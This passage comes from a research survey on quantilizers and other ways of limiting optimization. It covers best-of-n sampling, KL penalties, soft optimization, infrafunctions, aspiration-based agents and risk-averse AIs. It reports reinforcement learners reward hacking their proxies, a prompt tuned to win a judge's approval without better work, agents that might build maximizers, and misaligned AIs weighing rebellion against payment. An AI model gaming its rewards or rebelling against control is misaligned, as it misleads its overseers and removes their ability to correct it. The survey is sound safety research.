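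| Hopper: make a robot hop forward | How far it leans forward | Time before the attempt ends, plus distance | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a neural network to imitate only those. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy reward.

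The reinforcement learners all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball, which could then bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers truly performed better than these agents in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator, and in most of these comparisons the filtering did not help. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of *q* were not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but while it did outperform the maximizers, it mostly did not outperform imitation.

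In theory, quantilizers should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task where the hidden effects are never positive and Taylor's guarantee applies. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned to imitate them imperfectly. The shortage of data may have mattered most in pinball, where the top 1% of the demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 attempts in Hopper.

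In Hopper, Carey's program moved each joint by the average of the movements that the network predicted, instead of drawing a movement at random, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover a rule like that. The result better supports the simpler claim that filtering demonstrations by a flawed score can help when the score correlates with real performance among them. In Hopper it did, since the attempts that leaned forward most were also better.

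### Best-of-n sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws *n* responses, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is usually another neural network, trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer. Its score is therefore a proxy utility. Best-of-n and similar methods are also common in the later training of leading models, according to Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*

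The model's own distribution of responses serves as γ. The program can return a response *y* only if *y* is among the *n* draws. Each draw produces *y* with probability γ(*y*), and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore:

P(the program returns *y*) ≤ P(*y* is among the draws) ≤ *n* × γ(*y*)

Best-of-*n* sampling makes no response more than *n* times as likely as it is under the language model, which is the quantilizer's cap with *q* = 1/*n*. This cap alone implies that, for any non-negative cost function, the expected cost of a best-of-*n* response is at most *n* times that of an ordinary response from the language model, however bad the reward model is. The proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses among the draws, so the bound also covers programs that choose more cautiously.

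Best-of-n is still not quite a quantilizer. Suppose that there are no ties and that every response is individually rare. A response that outscores a fraction *u* of the model's responses then becomes *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely. With ten draws, the probabilities change by these factors:

| Share of responses that it outscores | Best of 10 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0 |
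| 80% | 1.3 | 0 |
| 95% | 6.3 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 10 |

Best-of-10 returns a response from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time. The quantilizer has a higher average score under the same cap, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies, but best-of-n is easier to run because it doesn't require estimating the cutoff.

As with any quantilizer, the bound helps only against failures that are rare to begin with. If a model gets 20% of arithmetic problems wrong, the bound for best-of-10 is useless because it allows an error rate of 200%.

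### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the model itself. To keep the trained policy π from drifting too far from the original model γ, they commonly penalize its KL divergence:

KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*) / γ(*y*))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The training objective is the expected reward minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In principle, the best policy gives each response *y* a probability proportional to γ(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/λ), where *r*(*y*) is the response's reward (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, 2026).

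A 0.1-quantilizer makes each response that it keeps ten times as likely, apart from any at the cutoff, so its KL divergence from γ is ln 10, or about 2.3. A different policy with the same divergence can do something much more extreme. Suppose that it gives probability *p* to a single response whose probability under γ is one in a million, and scales down all the others equally. Its divergence is then almost exactly

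*p* × ln(*p* × 1,000,000) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2, this comes to 2.26, which is within the budget. The policy can therefore give this response a fifth of the time, whereas the quantilizer can give it at most once in 100,000 times. The difference arises because the KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making the response 200,000 times as likely adds only 12.2 to that logarithm, which is then multiplied by the response's probability of 0.2.

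The chi-squared divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used as a penalty, falls between the two. If each kind of limit is set at the level of the 0.1-quantilizer, the one-in-a-million response can reach these probabilities:

| Limit | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| No response more than 10 times as likely | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence of at most ln 10 | about 1 in 5 |

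These are worst cases. A rare response reaches 20% under the formula for the best policy only if its reward exceeds that of the other responses by more than 12 times λ. Whether that happens depends on how large the reward model's errors can be. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Thomas Kwa and others that training with a KL penalty can still end in reward hacking when those errors have a heavy tail.

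Designers could remove extreme scores by replacing each score with its percentile among the model's own responses. The rewards would then be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the best policy would make no response more than about ten times as likely as it is under γ, which is almost the same cap as a 0.1-quantilizer's. Much of the danger therefore comes from combining a KL penalty with scores that have no upper limit.

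Khalaf and colleagues also assume that rewards are evenly spread, and describe a practical way to approximate this policy. Their "best-of-Poisson" method is best-of-n with a random number of draws. Its divergence from γ is within 0.007 of the divergence of the best policy with the same average reward. Their formula for its probabilities implies that it multiplies any response's probability by at most the average number of draws.

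### How quality changes as *n* grows

A larger *n* gives the program more good responses to choose from, but also more responses that the reward model overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In 2023 Leo Gao and others documented the typical result, in which real quality rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

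In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at *n* = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell much further as the search for high scores grew stronger, from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

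Huang and colleagues give a mathematical account of the fall. They let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model over the base model's responses, and prove that the loss due to these errors is at most about √*n* × ε. In Taylor's derivation from Goodhart's law, the loss can be as large as *n* × *k*, where *k* is the average size of the error. The square root appears because ε already gives more weight to large errors. If π is the best-of-n policy, then:

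(average error under π)² ≤ (average of π(*y*)/γ(*y*) under π) × ε² ≤ *n* × ε²

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the cap. With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can reach 0.1 at *n* = 100 and 0.5 at *n* = 2,500. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n loses about this much in some cases, apart from logarithmic factors.

A small *n* can also do badly, because the draws may not include a good response. The best *n* balances the two losses, but it depends on ε and on how often the model produces good responses. Designers may not know either, and the best *n* can differ between prompts.

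Quality doesn't have to fall, because a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, the result depended heavily on how good the reward model was. They drew 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Compared with a single draw, choosing among these answers with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while using the strongest raised it by 13.1%.

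Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose true quality is 1 for responses with proxy scores between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and for the top one in a million, but 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.10 with one draw, 0.93 with 30, 0.01 with 10,000 and almost 1 with ten million, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be typical of reward models, but designers can't assume it for scores higher than any they have checked.

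### Corrections that help

The simplest correction is to choose *n* well. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, finds the point where further selection stops helping, using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks randomly among the *n* draws but favours higher proxy scores. In one test, they made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

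Another test used trained reward models as proxies, with a better reward model standing in for true quality. The method found a good setting when one existed. When the proxy always worked against true quality, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. The main drawback is that designers need true scores for the calibration, and these are hardest to get for tasks where people can't judge the results.

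*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a method that sets the strength of selection separately from the number of draws. The method draws *N* responses and returns a random one from the top 1/*M* of them. As *N* grows, it approaches a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M*.

Suppose that *M* is 10 and the program draws 1,000 responses. It picks at random from the top 100, so each draw has at most a 1% chance of being returned. A response's probability of being returned is therefore at most 1,000 × γ(*y*) × 1%, which is ten times its probability under γ. Ordinary best-of-1,000 could make a response up to 1,000 times as likely. Sriraman and Block prove that their guarantee doesn't get worse when extra computing power is used to draw more responses.

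They also defend ordinary best-of-n, proving that with a well-chosen *n* it is close to the best possible method as measured by win rate, which is how often a response is better than one from a comparison model. Win rate suits chatbots, which are usually judged by which of two answers people prefer. It is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because a disastrous response counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Huang and colleagues instead measured average true reward, which reflects the size of a failure, and by that measure best-of-n can fall well short of the best method.

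Huang and colleagues' correction resembles a quantilizer with a gradual cutoff. It gives zero probability to responses that score below the cutoff and multiplies the probability of the others by a factor that increases linearly with their score. They derive this rule from a chi-squared penalty. If scores have an upper limit, the multiplier does too, no matter how many responses the program draws, so the rule has its own cost bound.

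In the test with Phi-3-Mini, this rule raised accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest reward model, whereas best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the strongest reward model, the rule did slightly worse than best-of-*n*. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used the rule's best setting but kept *n* fixed at a very high value.

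Yu and colleagues make the scoring more cautious. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the language model's typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. A quantilizer treats all high-scoring responses alike, but this method penalizes those that produce unusual activity in the reward model.

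These are its results, with the accuracy at the best *n* followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512:

| Selection rule | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

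"Caution alone" ignores the reward model's score and picks the answer that looks most familiar. It was the best rule on both of the less familiar sets of problems, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on answers to school mathematics problems. Using the reward model's score on those sets led to worse choices. Capping a bad score's influence limits the damage but can't make the score reliable.

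Wang and colleagues instead score each answer with a weighted combination of several judge models, and set the weights using 200 questions with known answers. With Gemma-3-1B producing the answers, average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n. With Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of their four models, the two methods were about equal.

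In a separate test with multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues deliberately made the reward model inaccurate. When it was right less than about 40% of the time, the calibration gave it a negative weight, so a higher reward score counted against an answer. A quantilizer would not do this, because it always treats a higher proxy score as better.

### Who was building on quantilizers

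The two reinforcement learning papers cite Taylor and set out to study her proposal. Most of the language model research began instead with the question of how to get better answers by using more computing power on each prompt. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cite her. Sriraman and Block derive their top-fraction rule from a penalty on any probability a policy gives a response beyond *M* times the base model's probability for it, not from Taylor's cost bound.

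Carey writes that Nikhil Mishra and colleagues had rediscovered quantilization earlier, in 2017, as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. Their proxy was the model's prediction of how well a plan would turn out.

Several groups arrived at similar rules, which is modest evidence for the basic idea. Anyone with a trusted source of options and an untrusted score will want to limit how far the score can move the choice, and capping probability ratios is a natural way to do that. However, these researchers were mainly trying to prevent a loss of quality, whereas Taylor was trying to prevent disasters. A method that works well for preserving quality may be untested at preventing disasters.

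### From chatbots to capable agents

Experiments with current language models suggest that selecting answers more aggressively with a weak reward model can make them worse, and that limiting selection or penalizing unfamiliar answers can preserve most of the gains from selection. The models tested had roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems. In these tests, the harm consisted of wrong or less helpful answers.

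None of these experiments could measure how often a model produces very rare disasters before selection, and the cost bound depends on that rate. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt, and Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600. Even the larger pool has only about a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million response.

Best-of-n also relies on the discarded draws being harmless. A chatbot can write ten replies and delete nine, but a trading system can't make ten sets of real trades and keep the best. An agent would have to choose among plans before carrying them out, using predictions of their results. The proxy would then also depend on the accuracy of those predictions, and a capable agent's plans may be hard to predict or judge. If the agent draws ten options at every step, the factors multiply across steps, as they do for a quantilizer that makes repeated decisions.

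Increases in a response's probability can also multiply during training. Some developers train a model to imitate its own best-of-*n* responses, which removes the need to draw many responses each time. If they did this three times with *n* = 10, a response could become 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original model, even if the imitation were perfect each time.

Changes to a system's instructions have no comparable cap. Wahi describes an automated change to a prompt that raised a judge's approval of the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more precise at its actual task, identifying defects. Developers can limit how many words such a change adds or removes, but even a one-line instruction can greatly alter a model's behaviour. An agent that keeps notes or rewrites its own instructions could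 therefore move far from its base distribution, even if it chose each response from only ten draws.

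## Later proposals for limiting optimization

Taylor's cost bound holds for any *q*, so it doesn't help designers choose one, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its own rule. Later proposals try to fix one or both problems. We can test them on the school's five fundraising plans, which range from a bake sale that raises $500 to a sale of families' personal data that raises $50,000. The staff would choose the data sale 2% of the time.

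### Statistical limits on selectivity

El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who tied Goodhart's law to the tail of the proxy's errors, also give a rule of thumb that bears on *q*. They rank options by the proxy, keep the top fraction and ask whether proxy and goal still go together among the options that remain. If ρ is the correlation over all options and the errors have a heavy tail, they warn that keeping a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With normally distributed errors, the correlation holds up until the fraction is roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1. The two formulas give very different limits:

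| Correlation between proxy and goal | Smallest fraction, heavy-tailed errors | Smallest fraction, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 48% (49% in the paper) | about 12% |
| 0.99 | about 14% | about 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | about 1 in 10^2,171 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9, which most people who design performance measures would welcome, justifies discarding only about the worst half of the options. A 0.01-quantilizer would need a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, selection beyond this limit does no harm, because the average true value keeps rising as the correlation weakens.

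Heavy tails matter because, among options that pass a score threshold, the worse ones tend to score higher. Suppose that errors follow a power law in which errors above a given large number average 1.67 times that number. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach a score of 10, and when it does, its score averages 16.7. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, so when it passes, its error averages 15 and its score averages 16.

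The limits for heavy-tailed errors are rough. They come from cases where the goal stays within a fixed range. In one case where the goal also had a heavy tail, the reversal came only at about one option in 4 million, whereas under the rule of thumb it would have come near one in 256. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, harder selection makes the proxy more reliable.

Crossing the threshold isn't always disastrous. If the true value is bounded and the errors are independent of it, extreme selection eventually returns the average true value to what it would be without selection. The danger arises when the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average true value can then fall without limit, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

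They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 settings, the one with the best measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539.

### Soft optimization

A single correlation can't represent a proxy that is more trustworthy for some policies than for others. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) describes the designers' knowledge more fully by giving the agent a probability distribution φ over the true value of each policy, which should be narrower where the evidence is better. The loss on a policy is −log φ of its true value, so it is large when φ gave that value a low probability. Designers also need an upper bound *B* on the average loss over policies drawn from γ. They can estimate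 *B* from held-out policies whose value people have judged, then add a margin for sampling error.

Gillen then applies the quantilizer's cost bound to the loss itself. If the agent makes no policy more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ, its average loss is at most (*B* + *C*)/*q* − *C*, where *C* is a constant that keeps the loss plus *C* from being negative. Many utility functions *V* are consistent with that limit. The agent assumes the worst of them and chooses the distribution over policies

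*p* = argmax over *p* of (min over *V* of E_*p*[*V*])

More selective choices raise the proxy score, but they also loosen the limit and admit worse utility functions. This trade-off determines *q*, so nobody has to pick it by hand. In a toy example with 40 policies, *q* fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the goal improved.

Taylor had proved that if designers know only the average size of the proxy's errors, the result is always a quantilizer. With the richer information in φ, the agent can also drop high-scoring policies whose value is too uncertain. It then behaves like a quantilizer that ranks policies by a cautious estimate of their value.

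A simplified version shows the difference. Suppose that the school's designers are uncertain by $40,000 about the data sale and by $1,000 about every other plan. Suppose also that squared errors, measured in units of each plan's own uncertainty, average at most 1 over γ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average overestimate is then at most the square root of (the average squared uncertainty of the chosen plans, divided by *q*). The best guarantee comes at *q* = 0.28:

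| Plan | Expected money | Uncertainty | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.28 | Soft optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell families' personal data | $50,000 | $40,000 | 7% | 0% |
| Hold an auction | $5,000 | $1,000 | 29% | 29% |
| Write to local businesses | $3,000 | $1,000 | 64% | 71% |
| Run a raffle | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Hold a bake sale | $500 | $1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Guaranteed average | | | −$13,400 | $1,700 |

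This improves on skipping the very top of the ranking. The agent drops the data sale because it is uncertain, but would keep a high-scoring plan that people understood well.

The improvement depends entirely on φ being uncertain about plans with hidden harm, such as the data sale. If the designers were as confident about the data sale as about the raffle, the same calculation would select the sale every time and put the school's gain at $42,900 or more. With the $60,000 of hidden harm from the earlier example, the school would actually lose $10,000. Estimating *k* raises the same problem, since held-back data can easily miss a plan as rare as the data sale.

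A commenter on Gillen's essay objected more generally that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality is of little use until designers know which worst case resembles the real problem. Gillen agreed, but argued that his limit has an intuitive meaning and that designers can measure it instead of guessing.

He also conceded two objections that quantilizers had already faced. The first is that the method limits what a system can do, which will tempt its owners to bypass the limit. The second is that the agent might build a maximizer. His best idea for preventing this was to penalize policies that gain much more power than the designers expect.

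There has been little practical work on soft optimization. The *AISC team report* describes a 2023 study of its foundations by a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. For the 2025 camp, Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposed experiments in games with deliberate reward hacks and with small language models. Kolb would replace the quantilizer's sharp cutoff with a smooth curve, so that the reward levels off above a threshold and a standard learning algorithm can use it. One difficulty is that an agent that learns from high-scoring runs can't easily separate good choices from luck, so it may learn to gamble. The proposal contains no results, and nobody appears to have tested soft optimization on a capable system.

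### Infrafunctions

Under ordinary expected utility, an agent has a reason to remove any random step that sometimes leads to worse actions, because a mixture of actions can't have a higher average than its best component. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, by Alex Appel, changes the standard by which the agent judges its choices. An infrafunction contains a set *S* of possible utility functions, and it scores a distribution over actions by the lowest average that any of them gives:

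F(*p*) = min over *V* in *S* of E_*p*[*V*]

Suppose *S* includes, for each action, a function under which that action is terrible. Any single action then scores badly, but a random mixture of actions can score well, since no one function can make every action in it terrible. Choosing at random is then the best policy by the agent's own standard.

Quantilizers are a special case. The set *S* contains every utility function within a certain distance of the proxy, and Appel shows that the way of measuring this distance determines how the agent behaves:

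- If the limit is on the average absolute error over γ, the best policy is a quantilizer.
- If it is on the root-mean-square error, the agent multiplies each action's probability under γ by the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. Huang and colleagues' gradual cutoff for language models has the same form.
- If it is on the largest error anywhere, the agent maximizes over the actions that γ allows.

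For the school, a root-mean-square error of about $7,200 gives a threshold of about $500. The agent then holds the auction 18% of the time, writes to businesses 25%, runs the raffle 7.5% and sells the data 49.5%, even though its randomness is perfectly stable. A 0.2-quantilizer would sell the data only 10% of the time. The new agent sells it more often because a limit on squared errors restricts how large an error a rare plan can have. Under this limit, the data sale could be overrated by at most about $51,000, whereas an average absolute error of $7,200 would allow $360,000.

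The main advance is in reflective stability. An agent that updates its infrafunction correctly keeps making the best choices by its original standard, so a quantilizer that works this way has no incentive to become an ordinary maximizer of its proxy. This partly fills a gap that Demski and Garrabrant identified.

A commenter replied that most of the difficulty is in making the assumed limit on errors hold. If the proxy is accurate on average over γ, including for policies that build other agents, then an ordinary quantilizer that chooses one policy at the start is already safe from building a disastrous maximizer. With a simple γ, however, policies that create an optimizer may fill most of the top of the ranking, and the proxy may badly overrate them. Infrafunctions could help by marking unfamiliar situations as ones where the true utility might be very low. But the commenter noted that the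 agent would then also have a reason to stop people from creating such situations.

No one seems to have tried infrafunctions on a capable system. The closest experiment concerns a related theory, in which the agent is uncertain about the world rather than about its goal. In May 2026, Manish Aryal and colleagues presented a reinforcement learning agent that plans for the worst of a set of possible environments. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research papers, reports that the agent had lower regret than classical agents in specific scenarios.

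### Aspiration-based agents

Soft optimizers and agents with infrafunctions still maximize something, even if it is a worst-case value. The SatisfIA project, which includes Jobst Heitzig, tries to avoid maximizing altogether. Its series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents whose goals are constraints, or "aspirations". *Formal framework, basic algorithm* sets out the simplest form, in which the agent must make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, while other versions use a range instead of a single target.

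The agent passes its aspiration from one step to the next, and the project proves that it meets the target if the target is feasible. The agent can do this by keeping the same relative position within the range that is still achievable. Suppose a school wants to raise another $1,500 on average. After the next event, it will be able to raise anything from $0 to $4,000 if the weather is good, or from $0 to $2,000 if it is bad. Good and bad weather are equally likely, so the average range is $0 to $3,000, and the target is halfway along it. The agent therefore aims for the midpoint of each range, $2,000 in good weather and $1,000 in bad weather, which averages $1,500.

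An upper limit addresses the problem of the sorcerer's cauldron. An agent that aims for a 95% chance of a full cauldron has no reason to add water once the chance reaches 95%. The limit also rules out making as many paperclips as physically possible, an outcome that an ordinary satisficer accepts.

The weakness is that an agent can meet a target in both good and bad ways. If the school's target is $3,000, the agent could always write to local businesses, or it could sell the families' data 5% of the time and hold a bake sale otherwise. Both policies average $3,000, so the aspiration doesn't distinguish between them, whereas a quantilizer can at least use γ to identify plans people rarely choose. Choosing at random among policies that meet the target is safe only if harmful ones are rare.

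The project therefore adds general safety criteria, similar to impact measures, to choose among the policies that meet the target. This removes the need for a trusted base distribution but brings back another open problem from the 2016 agenda. If the agent maximizes its score on those criteria, it could also exploit errors in them.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a two-month internship project, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted two standard learning algorithms to pursue a target. Early results were promising in multi-armed bandits, which are simple repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, but fell short in more complex environments. These experiments were far from a test on a capable system, and there seems to be no such test from 2025 or 2026.

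### Risk-averse AIs

An agent can also keep maximizing while large gains become worth very little to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to have this attitude to resources such as money and computing power. For an AI with wealth *w* in dollars, including the present value of future payments, the recommended utility function is

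*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

The number α sets how quickly extra dollars lose their value, and utility never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The purpose is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it enormous wealth, and that there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars for cooperating. It cooperates if

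0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

This requires about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI with the same beliefs that valued every dollar equally would demand 98% of everything it could win.

Designers don't need to set α exactly. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment would be $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for a very productive system. If α were much too large, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment it might not receive.

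The school example shows how much this differs from quantilization. A system that applied this utility function to the money raised would still sell the families' data, because $50,000 for certain is better than any smaller sum. If the sale had a 10% chance of raising nothing, the system would choose the auction instead. Risk aversion makes it avoid uncertainty about the proxy, but not harms that the proxy omits. Thornley and MacAskill would instead pay the AI its own wage and withhold it for misbehaviour, which works only if somebody notices the misbehaviour. A quantilizer limits the probability of the sale even if nobody would notice it.

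The cauldron example suggests that diminishing returns wouldn't stop an AI from using up the world's resources to check that it had finished its task, since a limit on utility doesn't remove the incentive to become slightly more certain. One reader of Forethought's newsletter had hoped that diminishing returns would also solve this problem. In the same discussion, one of the authors called quantilizers similar in spirit and said that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling from the top fraction of a language model's responses partly solves this, but it restricts the model's output without changing its preferences.

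Risk aversion answers the self-modification objection better. An agent with this utility function satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look attractive to it. It also rejects a set of independent gambles if it would reject each one alone, so facing many gambles gives it no reason to abandon its caution. Like other maximizers, it generally has reason to keep its utility function if it foresees the effects of changing it.

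The approach fails against an AI that considers a successful rebellion more likely than payment, because no offer is then large enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and want to make deals with earlier, less confident systems, which could reveal their own misalignment and help to align later ones. Some readers worried that cautious AIs would not attempt the early, unsuccessful rebellions that might alert the world. Someone replied in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* that an attempt serious enough to convince people would also have a serious chance of succeeding.

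The other uncertainty is whether risk aversion learned in training will hold at high stakes. Researchers can reward the right choices between small gambles, but they can't safely offer a real opportunity to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill report that in their group's first experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training models' character could make them risk-averse in unfamiliar settings, and that the amount of training text mattered most. Those models had between 9 and 31 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

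*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium of leading models, which is the share of a gamble's average value that an agent would give up for certainty, but did not train the models to be risk-averse. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had a premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10% to 24%, while two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale.

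The leading models are more cautious when the stakes are higher, as Thornley and MacAskill want, but far less cautious than their proposal calls for. A model with a 15% risk premium would accept about $4.25 million in place of a 50% chance of $10 million, whereas one with α = 0.01 would accept $69.
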